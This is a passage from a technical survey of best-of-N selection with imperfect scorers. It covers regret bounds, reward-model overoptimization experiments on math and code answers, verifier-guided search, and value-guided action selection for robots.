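The guaranteed gain of best-of-N is the winner's lead over the average estimate minus σ√(N − 1). For normally distributed scores, the lead grows much more slowly than √N, so the guarantee eventually falls without limit. With scores that have a standard deviation of 1 and errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, the averages are:

| N | Estimated gain | Largest possible error | Guaranteed gain |
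|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.87 | 0.16 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 1.32 | 0.10 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.94 | −0.17 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 2.78 | −0.71 |

This is a fairly good selector. If its errors were random, its scores would correlate at 0.87 with the true values, and more samples would always help. The falling guarantee means that beyond about 11 candidates, the size of the errors no longer rules out a loss. The agent's actual results do not necessarily fall.

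A gentler rule can do better. By the same inequality, no rule's estimated gain exceeds d times the standard deviation of the scores. If σ is at least as large as that standard deviation, the possible error cancels any estimated gain, and the only safe choice is a random pick. If σ is smaller, Bakshi and Bose prove that the best guarantee comes from a form of soft selection with weights

wᵢ = max(0, (Q̂ᵢ − c)/λ).

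The constant c makes the weights average 1, and a smaller λ shifts more weight to high scores. The best λ satisfies λ·d = σ, and a program can find it from the scores, given a value for σ. This rule's guarantee is never negative.

The import-error example barely qualifies, because its scores have a standard deviation of 0.261 and its errors 0.258. The rule picks reading the file 33% of the time, rerunning the test 24%, installing the library 43% and submitting never. This gives an average chance of success of 0.415, compared with 0.35 for a random pick and 0.20 for the top-scoring command. The guaranteed part of this gain is less than 0.002, so a rule can help far more than can be guaranteed in advance.

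The condition is simpler if the scores are first rescaled to match the true values as closely as possible. Some gain can then be guaranteed exactly when the scores and true values are positively correlated across the candidates. This guarantees the direction of the gain but not its size.

### Regret and the number of samples

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyzes how close selection can come to a good policy. The paper defines regret as the average true value of a comparator, which is any policy one would like to match, minus that of the chosen candidate. It assumes that values lie between 0 and a known maximum, which is 1 for an agent's chance of success. It measures the selector's quality by ε², the mean squared error of the selector's scores on the proposer's samples.

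Their coverage coefficient C is the average, over the comparator's actions, of the comparator's probability for the action divided by the proposer's. A comparator that always reads the file has C = 4 if the proposer writes that command a quarter of the time, and C = 100 if it does so once in a hundred draws. A large C therefore means poor coverage. With a maximum value of 1, and up to a constant factor, the regret of best-of-N is at most

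C·ln(1/ε²)/N + ε√N,

provided that N is at least about C·ln(1/ε²).

The coverage term, C·ln(1/ε²)/N, falls as N grows because the candidates become more likely to include one as good as the comparator's. The error term, ε√N, rises because best-of-N can make an action up to N times as likely as the proposer does. The mean squared error on the chosen action can therefore reach N·ε². This is nearly Bakshi and Bose's bound, except that ε also counts errors shared by all candidates.

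Ignoring logarithms, the two terms balance when N is about (C/ε)^(2/3), and the regret is then about (C·ε²)^(1/3). Huang and colleagues prove that no selection method can guarantee a regret below a quarter of √C·ε. Making the errors 1,000 times smaller therefore reduces the regret bound of best-of-N by a factor of only 100, while the bound for the best possible method would fall by a factor of 1,000. A better analysis could not close this gap, because for every N there is a problem with good coverage on which best-of-N has a regret of at least about ε^(2/3).

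The guarantee is stronger when coverage is uniform, meaning that the largest ratio of the comparator's probability to the proposer's, C∞, is small. The coverage term shrinks exponentially with the number of samples N, like exp(−N/C∞). About C∞·ln(1/ε) samples then reduce the regret to a near-optimal level of roughly ε√C∞, up to a logarithmic factor.

For an agent, a natural comparator is the proposer restricted to good commands. If the proposer writes a good command with probability p, both C and C∞ equal 1/p, so this more favorable result applies. With p = 0.25 and ε = 0.05, it suggests about 12 samples and a regret of up to 0.17, before an unspecified constant. So even for a rather accurate critic, the theory is better at describing how these quantities scale than at predicting an agent's success rate.

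### The pessimistic algorithm

In best-of-N, N controls both how many candidates the program sees and how strongly it trusts the scores. Huang and colleagues separate these roles in an algorithm they call InferenceTimePessimism, which works in three steps:

1. Draw N candidates and score them.
2. Give each candidate the weight max(0, (score − c)/β), with c chosen so that the weights average 1.
3. Go through a fresh set of candidates and accept each one with a probability proportional to its weight. Return the first one accepted, or an ordinary draw if the program accepts none.

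The weights have the same form as in Bakshi and Bose's rule, with β in place of λ. For values between 0 and 1, no action becomes more than roughly 1/β times as likely as under the proposer, however large N is. This cap limits how often rare, badly overrated actions are chosen. Huang and colleagues call the method pessimistic because it is equivalent to subtracting a penalty that grows as the choice moves away from the proposer, where the scores are less trustworthy.

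With enough samples, the regret is at most about

√C·ε + β·C + ε²/β.

If β is too large, the choice is too conservative, and if it is too small, the choice relies too much on the value estimate. Setting β = ε/√C brings all three terms to √C·ε, which is within a constant factor of the lower bound for any method. This takes about √C/ε samples, up to logarithmic factors. More samples do not weaken the guarantee, though results that start out better than it can still decline toward it as N grows.

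The right β depends on C and ε, which are usually unknown. On some tasks, best-of-N could not reach this regret even if both were known.

### Counting wins instead of value

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favourable verdict on best-of-N by changing three assumptions:

| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
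|---|---|---|
| Goal | High average true value | High win rate against the proposer |
| Selector's error | Mean squared error of the scores | Share of pairs in the wrong order |
| Distance to the comparator | Average probability ratio C | Comparator's probability in excess of M times the proposer's |

The win rate is the probability that the chosen candidate is truly better than a random draw from the proposer, with ties counting half. Sriraman and Block argue that this measure suits written answers, where people usually say which of two answers they prefer and nobody observes a true numerical reward. They also point out that doubling every score changes the squared error but not the choice. Their pairwise error, ε_pw, depends only on the order of the scores.

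They prove that the win-rate regret of best-of-N is at most a constant times

N·ε_pw·L + excess(N/L), where L = ln(1/ε_pw).

Here excess(M) is the distance in the last row of the table. If the comparator always reads the file, an action the proposer suggests a quarter of the time, excess(M) is 1 − M/4 for M below 4 and zero for M of 4 or more. Sriraman and Block also prove a matching lower bound for all selection methods, so best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal for the win rate, up to a logarithmic factor.

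This does not refute the earlier result, because Huang and colleagues' bad cases involve rare actions with very large differences in value, which hardly affect a win rate. In both papers, too large an N leads to overoptimization. To remedy this, Sriraman and Block choose M separately from N and pick at random from the top N/M candidates, for example from the top 16 of 64 when M = 4. The regret of this rule is at most about excess(M) + M·ε_pw + 1/N, which does not rise with N. They also construct cases where the weighting rule behind Huang and colleagues' algorithm does worse on win rate than this rule by any chosen factor.

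For agents, average value is usually a better goal than win rate. Suppose almost every command the proposer writes has a 0.60 chance of leading to success. Very rarely, it writes a better one with a 0.62 chance, or one that ruins the task. With enough candidates, a selection rule picks the better kind 19 times out of 20 and the ruinous kind otherwise. Its win rate is about 95%, but its average chance of success is 0.589, which is worse than using no selector. Sriraman and Block prove that if values have no upper limit, even a tiny pairwise error allows an arbitrarily large loss of average value. An agent's success probabilities cannot exceed 1, so its losses are limited, but win rate still doesn't measure their size.

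When every candidate is either right or wrong, the two goals coincide, and Huang and colleagues also find best-of-N close to optimal. This case fits a choice among finished attempts, which pass or fail. The more critical verdict still applies to a choice among commands halfway through a task, because their chances of success can take any value between 0 and 1.

### Selectors that judge right or wrong

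When each candidate is either correct or incorrect, *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) replaces bounds with an exact formula based on the selector's ROC curve. The curve plots T(F), the share of correct candidates that score above a threshold, against F, the share of incorrect candidates that do, as the threshold is lowered. A good selector's curve rises steeply at first.

Best-of-N fails when an incorrect candidate has the highest score. Let p be the probability that a candidate is correct. Take an incorrect candidate whose score is at or below that of a share F of the incorrect candidates. Any other candidate scores lower with probability

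ψ(F) = (1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − T(F)).

All N − 1 others score lower with probability ψ(F)^(N−1). Averaging over F, and counting the N candidates that could be the incorrect winner, gives

accuracy = 1 − (1 − p)·N·∫₀¹ ψ(F)^(N−1) dF.

Accuracy never falls as N grows if the curve is concave, meaning that its slope never increases from left to right. A higher score is then at least as strong evidence that a candidate is correct as a lower one. Overoptimization therefore requires a curve that is not concave, as in the cases from Yano and colleagues in which accuracy rises and then falls, and the highest scores belong mostly to incorrect candidates.

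Different parts of the curve matter for small and large N. For N = 2, the gain depends only on p and the area under the curve, which is the probability that a correct candidate outscores an incorrect one. For large N, only the slope at the bottom left matters. If the curve starts at zero with slope k, accuracy approaches

k·p/(k·p + 1 − p).

With p = 0.25, this limit is 50% for k = 3 and 90% for k = 27. If some correct candidates outscore every incorrect one, accuracy approaches 100%.

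This is why results at small N may not predict results at large N. Suppose a quarter of the proposer's candidates are correct. One selector is perfect, and another is perfect except that it gives the top score to a kind of incorrect candidate that makes up 1% of all proposals. With four candidates, they are right 68% and 66% of the time, a difference that a small test would miss. With 64 candidates, the perfect selector is almost always right and the other is right 53% of the time. Dorner and colleagues prove this more generally. For any selector whose accuracy does not approach 100% as N grows, and for any chosen N, there are two other selectors with nearly the same accuracy up to that N. Beyond it, the accuracy of one eventually falls to zero and the accuracy of the other rises to 100%.

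The formula also closely predicted the measured accuracy on individual arithmetic questions, with each curve estimated from 1,000 sampled answers. On one question, several selectors performed almost identically up to N = 3 and then diverged. Rejection sampling keeps drawing candidates until a score passes a threshold. For a concave curve, it is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of samples, though both methods approach the same limit.

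### How well the assumptions fit an agent

Independent sampling is a reasonable assumption if the program calls the proposer separately for each candidate. It fails if the program asks for a list of different ideas in one call, because each idea depends on the ones before it. The Cauchy–Schwarz bound still holds for such a list, but it compares selection with a random pick from the list, which may be worse than the proposer's usual action.

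Agents often sample the same command several times, which makes the worst case milder. If k of the N candidates are the chosen command, the distance d falls to √(N/k − 1). For a command that the proposer writes with probability p, this approaches √(1/p − 1) as N grows, so the risk is greatest for commands that the proposer rarely writes. In the import-error example, where each command has a probability of a quarter, the distance levels off near √3 even with thousands of samples.

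The assumption of a small average error is harder to check. A critic's loss on held-out data includes both its own error and the randomness of the outcomes. If an action succeeds 35% of the time, even an exact estimate has a mean squared error of 0.23 against the recorded successes and failures, so an ε² of 0.01 can easily go unnoticed. Measuring ε directly requires running the proposer many times from the same state and action. Comparing several critics trained on the same data is easier, but in Bakshi and Bose's robot tests the critics' disagreement understated the true spread of errors by a factor of up to 2.8.

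The bounds also apply to one state at a time, while developers usually measure average error across many states. An average ε² of 0.01 could mean an ε² of 0.5 in one state out of 50 and exact scores in the other 49. Selection may lead the agent to states that the proposer seldom reaches, where the critic has had little training data. The critic's error on the proposer's usual states does not limit its error there.

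If the errors in the states that the agent actually visits are known, guarantees for single choices extend to the whole run. The agent's expected gain over a run is the expected sum of the advantages of its actions in those states, so a rule whose average advantage is not negative in any of them cannot make the agent worse overall. Bakshi and Bose prove a similar result for robots, with extra terms for the planner's limited horizon and the noise in its proposals.

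A guarantee based only on the proposer's own runs is much weaker. Best-of-N can make an action N times as likely, so it can make a run of T actions up to N^T times as likely. With four candidates and ten turns, d for the whole run can reach about 1,000. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (*Correlated Proxies*, 2024) therefore measure distance by how often a policy visits each state-action pair, instead of comparing only its action probabilities within each state. They prove that penalising this distance can guarantee an improvement in true reward, and that a stronger correlation between the proxy and true rewards allows a smaller penalty.

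Estimates that are always roughly right can still be useless for choosing actions. In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) give an example in which a program repeatedly picks 0 or 1 and earns more reward for more 1s. With exact values, their soft selection rule picks 1 about 73% of the time. They then replace the exact values with the value from one step earlier, which is always within a factor of two of the truth. Both options now get the same score, so the program picks 1 half the time, as it would with no selector.

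## Experiments on written answers with many samples

Experiments on written answers measure how trained selectors' errors affect results in practice, which worst-case bounds do not show. A program that answers a mathematics problem chooses once, with no later actions to consider, and an answer key shows whether the choice was right. Where no key exists, a larger reward model can judge the answer. Candidates also take little computation to produce, because no environment has to run.

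Researchers can also reuse the same samples for every N. They draw a large pool of n answers once, score them all, and calculate what would happen with smaller draws from the pool. If c answers in the pool are correct, a draw of N includes at least one correct answer with probability

1 − C(n − c, N)/C(n, N),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b items out of a. With 10 correct answers in a pool of 10,000, that is about 10% for N = 100. This makes it affordable to test N in the thousands, far more than the four or eight candidates that agents usually sample.

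### A peak at 400 samples

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced the school arithmetic benchmark GSM8K and a selector for it. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on about 7,500 problems, sampled 100 solutions to each, and labelled each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer. They then trained a second model of the same size to predict that label after each token. With 100 candidates per test problem, a 6-billion-parameter proposer and its selector slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that gave a single answer. With small training sets the selector did not help, probably because it memorised the correct answers instead of learning to recognise sound reasoning.

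The 6-billion-parameter system's accuracy rose up to 400 candidates and then started to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggested that a larger search eventually finds solutions that fool the selector. Later theory by Yano and colleagues shows that the decline does not require special trick solutions, because a wider spread of scores among incorrect answers is enough to cause it.

In the same experiments, further fine-tuning kept improving the proposer's single best guess but made its samples more alike, and coverage (the chance that 100 samples included a correct one) fell sharply. The team therefore stopped fine-tuning after two passes through the data. A large proposer with a small selector did much better than the reverse, which the team took as a sign that the selector often relied on coarse cues. *TinyGSM* (2023) confirmed that a separately trained selector helps small models. Its 1.3-billion-parameter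 proposer solved 68.2% of GSM8K problems alone, and selectors raised the small models' accuracy above 80%.

### A formula for the rise and fall

Measuring the decline precisely would take a huge number of human judgments, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold model". They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers to general instructions, then trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. The smaller models chose among sampled answers, and the gold model's score counted as the true value of the chosen answer.

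They plotted this score against how far best-of-N moves from the proposer, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the chosen answers, of the logarithm of how many times as likely the selection makes each answer. The calculation is short. If a share u of the proposer's answers score below a given answer, best-of-N makes that answer N·u^(N−1) times as likely. For the winning answer, ln u is −1/N on average, so

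KL = ln N + (N − 1)·(−1/N) = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

The formula assumes that no two answers have the same score. It depends only on N, so it is the same for every proposer and selector. Gao and colleagues use its square root, d, which grows much more slowly than the √(N − 1) in the worst-case bounds:

| N | KL | d |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 1.10 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 |
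| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 |

The average gold score of the chosen answers, measured from the proposer's own average, closely followed the curve

gold score = d(α − βd).

The constants α and β depend on the selector. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), at a height of α²/(4β), and returns to zero at twice that d, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If the peak were at N = 19, for example, the gain would be gone at about N = 8,000. A developer who overshoots the best N by a factor of two or three therefore loses little of the gain. Gao and colleagues chose this form after seeing results up to N = 1,000, then tested it at N up to 60,000, so its fit at large N was a prediction.

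Larger selectors reached better gold scores and had a smaller β, which moves the peak to a larger N. Both constants changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, selectors of every size performed close to chance. Four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons did not improve the gold score over one pass, but one pass over 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially.

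Increasing the proposer's size from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters made the gain from selection smaller, because the larger model's answers were better to begin with. The gold score still peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between the selector's score and the gold score was nearly the same.

Results on individual problems are much less regular than the average. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a selector with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge" at N = 10. From N = 100 to 1,000 it picked a description of a tornado, which the gold model scored well below the sponge. At N = 30,000 it picked an explanation of potholes, which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge, so the gold model's scores for riddles are evidently imperfect too.

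Gao and colleagues think the decline happens mainly because strong selection picks answers unlike those in the selector's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for instance, a selector may keep favoring length long after it stops helping. Independent, normally distributed noise cannot explain the decline, because it would only make selection less useful. Gao and colleagues also warn that their experiment leaves out any difference between the gold model's scores and what people want, and that reward models may resemble one another more than they resemble people.

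### How training data limit the gain

Gao and colleagues found a similar formula, d(α − β ln d), for reinforcement learning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that this formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found one using newer models in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their selectors have 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the selectors on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. For each selector, they recorded the highest average gold score at any N up to 8,192.

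This peak grew very slowly, in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. On the fitted curve, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the peak by as much as going from 300,000 to about 1.2 billion. The trend remained when the team added noise that changed a third of the labels. For the smallest selector, √(ln M) and ln M fit the data almost equally well (R² of 0.992 and 0.990), but the data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M.

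A simple argument explains why data limit the gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. If a fraction p of all possible answers is relevant to a given prompt, the comparisons cover at most about 2pM relevant ones on average. When true scores are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, no selection rule trained on these comparisons can gain more than

σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM))

on average, which is close to what choosing the best of 2pM answers would bring. The gain also cannot exceed σ√(2·KL). The useful KL divergence therefore grows like ln(pM), which means that N should grow roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons. Beyond that, extra candidates increase the risk of overoptimization without raising the limit on the gain. In the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, the gold scores were skewed rather than normal, so the measured trend does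 not depend on exactly normal scores.

### Having a correct answer and picking it

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, to sample 10,000 answers to each of 128 competition problems from the MATH benchmark. As the number of samples grew from 100 to 10,000, coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer, rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. They tried three ways to pick an answer from the same samples: the highest score from a reward model, the most common answer, and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. Over the same range, the method that improved most raised the share of problems answered correctly only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

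Dividing accuracy by coverage gives the share of solvable problems, those with at least one correct sample, for which that method picks a correct answer. This share was 49% at N = 100 and 42% at N = 10,000. The problems that become solvable only at large N are those where correct answers are rarest. If 1% of the answers are correct, for example, the highest scores must be 99 times as common among correct answers as among incorrect ones for the selector to be right half the time at large N. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026), a review of such experiments, recommends reporting coverage, selection accuracy when a correct answer is present, and overall accuracy separately.

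High coverage might also reflect lucky guesses, which no selector could recognise as correct from the reasoning. Brown and colleagues read 105 GSM8K solutions that ended in the correct answer and found sound reasoning in over 90% of them. This is reassuring for that model and benchmark, but it is less informative about a much weaker 160-million-parameter model they tested on MATH, whose coverage rose from 0.27% with one sample to 57% with 10,000.

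Newer selectors have narrowed the gap, at least for moderate N. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) reports that, on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, its selector had an error rate of 3.1%, compared with 24.7% for majority voting. Both rates are for 32 samples per problem and count only problems with both correct and incorrect samples.

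Gains are smaller on other tasks. In *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), which tests questions about videos, the strongest selector, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached 62.0%, compared with 55.6% for a single sample and 58.9% for a majority vote. On one benchmark, selection beat the vote by almost eight points but scored about one point lower than the selector did when answering without the candidates. A selector that is much stronger than the proposer may thus succeed mostly by solving the problem itself.

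Relevant training data can matter more than the selector's size. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) found that training the selector on geometry problems added 10 to 11 points, while enlarging it from 7 to 32 billion parameters added about four. On the hard problems, accuracy with a 7-billion-parameter selector rose from 45.0% with two samples to 50.7% with four, 54.3% with eight and 56.5% with 16, so each doubling helped less than the last.

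None of these three studies shows whether a strong selector would avoid a decline with thousands of candidates. The experiments that sample that many, including those by Aouad and colleagues and Yano and colleagues, use fairly small reward models. The evidence for overoptimization at very large N is therefore strongest for selectors much weaker than the best current ones.

### Tests that let wrong programs pass

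When the sampled answers are programs, a system can run each one against a set of tests and return the first that passes. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied this method on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks with incomplete tests. They used the original tests to select solutions and much larger test sets to check whether those solutions were correct. Typical false positives, which passed the original tests but not the larger ones, failed on an empty list or turned decimals into whole numbers, an error the original tests missed because they contained only whole numbers.

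More attempts make it more likely that something passes, but they do not make a passing solution more trustworthy. If each attempt at a task is correct with probability c and wrong but passing with probability w, the returned solution is correct with probability

c/(c + w),

whether it was the first attempt or the thousandth. This ratio, averaged over tasks, limits accuracy for any budget. Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models had lower limits because more of their passing solutions were wrong. Several could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however often they tried.

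Across a whole benchmark, the share of returned solutions that are wrong does rise with the number of attempts. Suppose that half the tasks are easy, with c = 0.5 and w = 0.01, and half are hard, with c = 0.01 and w = 0.03. After one attempt, 7% of the returned solutions are wrong, because nearly all the returned solutions are for easy tasks. With unlimited attempts, the program returns a solution for every task, and 38% of them are wrong.

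Whether the extra attempts are worthwhile depends on the penalty for a wrong solution. If a correct solution scores 1 and a wrong one loses r, returning a solution is worthwhile only when its probability of being correct is above r/(1 + r), which is 80% for r = 4. At that penalty, Stroebl and colleagues found that the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models in their main comparison, even ignoring the computation used. The best limit varied much more at lower penalties, and for some models the false positives increased only slowly.

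Real test sets also reject correct solutions. Brown and colleagues found that in CodeContests, a set of competition problems, 35 of the 122 test problems with Python solutions had reference solutions that failed the tests. In SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, 11.3% of the problems had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same code. More samples can make up for a test that rejects some correct solutions, but not for one that accepts wrong ones.

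*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) confirms the importance of errors in pass/fail verdicts by planting them deliberately. The experiment used 32 answers to each of 512 GSM8K questions from a model with about one billion parameters:

| Selector | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (average single answer) | 20.9% |
| Majority vote | 45.5% |
| Exact verdicts | 77.2% |
| 10% of verdicts reversed | 53.1% |
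| 30% of verdicts reversed | 28.7% |
| 50% of verdicts reversed | 21.1% |
| Checks only the answer's format | 21.3% |

Reversing one in ten of the selector's verdicts removes over 40% of the gain from exact verdicts, because incorrect answers can greatly outnumber correct ones. If 2% of the answers to a question are correct and the selector misjudges 10% of all answers at random, only about 16% of the answers that pass are correct. Drawing more answers does not change this percentage. A selector with 30% of its verdicts reversed is still right about each answer 70% of the time, but it does much worse than a majority vote, which needs no selector.

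### Choosing at each step of a solution

A program can also select among partial solutions, which is closer to what an agent does. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested beam search, in which the program keeps b partial solutions. At each step it writes eight continuations of each, scores all 8b, and keeps the best b, until it has b complete solutions.

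The team compared this with b independent solutions from the same proposer. They tested two 7-billion-parameter proposers, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, on GSM8K and MATH. One type of selector estimated Q by predicting whether a partial solution would lead to the correct answer. The other checked whether the steps so far were correct. The team measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct solution among the b.

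Search was clearly better with one solution and clearly worse with 32. The table gives its lead over independent sampling in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath on MATH, where level 5 is the hardest:

| Selector and number of solutions | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 | Level 5, absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts success, 1 | +11.6 | +21.3 | +7.0 | +1.2 |
| Predicts success, 32 | −3.1 | −15.6 | −23.9 | −32.8 |
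| Judges steps, 1 | +8.5 | +12.1 | +2.5 | +5.0 |
| Judges steps, 32 | −11.6 | −42.5 | −37.8 | −39.1 |

On the harder MATH problems, independent sampling overtook search with the success-predicting selector at just four solutions. On GSM8K, search with the step-judging selector led independent sampling by over 20 points with one solution, but it had fallen behind by the time there were 16 solutions and trailed by about 5 points at 32. Generating more continuations per step while keeping b at 8 did not help, and sometimes made the results worse.

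To find the cause, Yu and colleagues examined the unsolved problems in runs that kept 8 of 64 partial solutions at each step. They completed every partial solution 4 times for GSM8K and 16 times for MATH, and called it valid if any completion reached the correct answer. A search could fail because the proposer generated no valid partial solution at some step, or because the selector discarded all the valid ones. The selector caused 77% to 89% of the failures, depending on the model and benchmark. Selector failures were most common when few candidates were valid.

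These labels can be wrong because a partial solution with a small chance of success may fail all 16 completions and count as invalid, while another may count as valid because of one lucky completion. A separate test of the first step still suggests that the selector limits performance. As the number of candidates grew to 256, the set included a valid one for more problems, but the rate at which the selector kept at least one valid candidate rose only slightly, levelled off or fell.

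Even rare mistakes of this kind add up, because beam search cannot recover a partial solution it has discarded. If each step had a 95% chance of keeping at least one valid partial solution, only 21% of searches would still have one after 30 steps. Independently sampled solutions avoid this risk because no selector removes any of them before they are complete.

Comparing the methods by coverage puts search at a disadvantage because coverage rewards variety, and the solutions that survive a search often share their early steps. Coverage also ignores whether a method can pick out a correct answer, which independent sampling doesn't do and a user who wants one answer still needs. But the comparison also favors search by allowing it more computation. Search wrote eight continuations for each one it kept, so it had used much more computation when it fell behind. Yu and colleagues did not test larger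 selectors or more training data, and they suspect that noisy labels weakened the step-judging selector.

Newer results look better for search when the measure is the accuracy of a single returned answer. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Backtracking with Linear-in-Depth Search-Space Growth*, compared several methods on mathematics, programming and logic problems. In one experiment, a separate reward model guided Llama-3.1-8B. In the others, two Qwen3 models judged their own partial solutions. Average accuracies over four benchmarks were:

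| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 39.6% | 24.9% | 31.5% |
| Best-of-N on whole answers | 54.3% | 30.7% | 38.8% |
| Beam search | 56.9% | 34.4% | 40.7% |
| Width-limited search that can go back | 62.4% | 38.4% | 45.7% |

The Llama column uses different benchmarks from the other two columns. The last row is Xu and colleagues' own method, which keeps a limited number of partial solutions at each depth but can return to an earlier one when a promising path starts to score badly. This ability does not by itself explain the method's lead, because three other methods in the comparison also have it, and their averages ranged from 1.9 points below beam search to 0.7 points above it. The comparison does not show how these methods behave as the budget grows, so it does not contradict the crossover.

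### What carries over to actions

An agent that samples eight commands and runs one is close to Yu and colleagues' search with b = 1. Selection helped most in that setting, with gains for both selectors at every level of difficulty. But the gain from the success-predicting selector nearly vanished on the hardest problems when its training data had not included them, so such a selector may help agents little on unfamiliar tasks.

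The declines at hundreds or thousands of samples do not directly set a limit for agents. A single choice among eight candidates has a KL divergence of only 1.2, but an agent makes many choices in a run, and their divergences add up. Ten choices among four candidates total up to 6.4, more than one choice among 1,000 complete answers. The total is lower if the proposer often repeats the same command. Gao and colleagues also found that different methods can produce very different amounts of overoptimization at the same KL divergence, so an agent's developer cannot use their peak to decide when to stop.

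The larger difference is that an agent often cannot undo a bad choice, because each command changes the state that the next candidates start from. A program that writes answers can discard a solution and sample another from the same problem, and some searches can return to an earlier step.

This also makes the errors harder to measure. Yu and colleagues could complete the same partial solution 16 times to see whether it was still worth pursuing. Doing the same for actions requires an environment that can return to exactly the same state before each trial, as a robot simulator can.

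## Experiments on robot actions with known errors in the selector

A robot simulator computes how a robot and the objects around it will move. Because the simulator can return to a saved state, an experimenter can have a faulty selector score and choose an action, then score the same action with a perfect selector. The difference between the two scores is how much the faulty selector overrated the action.

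Most of the proposers in these experiments are vision-language-action models. These models take camera images and an instruction, such as "put carrot on plate", and generate motor commands, usually in short sequences called chunks.

### The first gains, and what happened with more candidates

In *Steering Your Generalists*, Nakamoto, Mees and colleagues (2024) introduced V-GPS, which uses a single learned value function to choose among the actions of any robot model. They trained the value function on about 175,000 recorded episodes. On six tasks with a real arm, with 20 trials per task, choosing among 50 sampled actions at each step raised the average success rate of a model called Octo from 24% to 44%. Much of the gain came from better timing. For example, Octo tended to drop a mushroom before the gripper was over the cloth, and the value function gave higher scores to actions that kept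 the gripper closed until then.

Kwok, Agia and colleagues (2025), in *RoboMonkey*, trained a selector on comparisons instead. They sampled actions for recorded situations and, in each pair, labelled the action closer to the human demonstrator's as better, which gave them 20 million comparisons without human labelling. The proposer was OpenVLA, a seven-billion-parameter model. On four real tasks with unfamiliar objects or instructions, the selector raised OpenVLA's success rate from 35% to 60% (14 to 24 successes in 40 trials). V-GPS, with the same proposer, reached 30%. In simulation, RoboMonkey reached 47.5%, nine points above OpenVLA alone, and on a separate set of longer tasks it raised success from 49.8% to 56.5%.

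The main simulation results in both papers are probably somewhat too high. Each team tried six combinations of settings and reported the best one, per policy for V-GPS and per task for RoboMonkey. The highest of six noisy success rates tends to overstate the true rate, which is another case of the optimizer's curse. The proposer without a selector had no settings to choose from, so its results were not inflated in this way. Both teams used fixed settings on the real robots.

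Nakamoto and colleagues also varied the number of candidates. They compared two value functions on a simulated task of putting an eggplant in a basket. One used implicit Q-learning and the other used Cal-QL, which lowers the estimates for actions unlike those in the recordings.

| Candidates | Success with implicit Q-learning | Success with Cal-QL |
|---|---|---|
| No selector | 49% | 49% |
| 10 | 59% | 77% |
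| 30 | 47% | 81% |
| 50 | 42% | 84% |
| 100 | 35% | 63% |

With implicit Q-learning, selecting among 30 candidates was already worse than using no selector. The penalty in Cal-QL moved the peak to a larger number of candidates, but performance still declined after it. On a second task, picking up a can, neither value function showed a clear trend. Picking at random among Octo's samples succeeded 49% of the time on the eggplant task, so the gains came from the value function's scores. Using the value function to select among random movements never succeeded, because none of the movements were any good.

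Kwok and colleagues saw a similar decline when they measured the distance between the chosen action and the demonstrator's. The V-GPS value function's choices got worse beyond eight candidates, while RoboMonkey's kept improving up to 64. This comparison favors RoboMonkey because its selector learned to predict this distance. An action can also differ from the demonstration and work just as well.

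*Adjoint Guidance Flow* (2026) tested best-of-N with a learned critic on the MolmoAct2 model and found a more severe failure. Success collapsed on all four sets of tasks as N grew, and four candidates worked best on every task that had any success. The same critic worked well when it only made small corrections to the proposer's actions. The researchers checked for mundane causes, such as a reversed ranking, and found none. They also report that the gap between the chosen action's predicted value and the average candidate's kept growing with N. This is weak evidence of overoptimization, because the highest score in a larger sample is higher on average with any selector.

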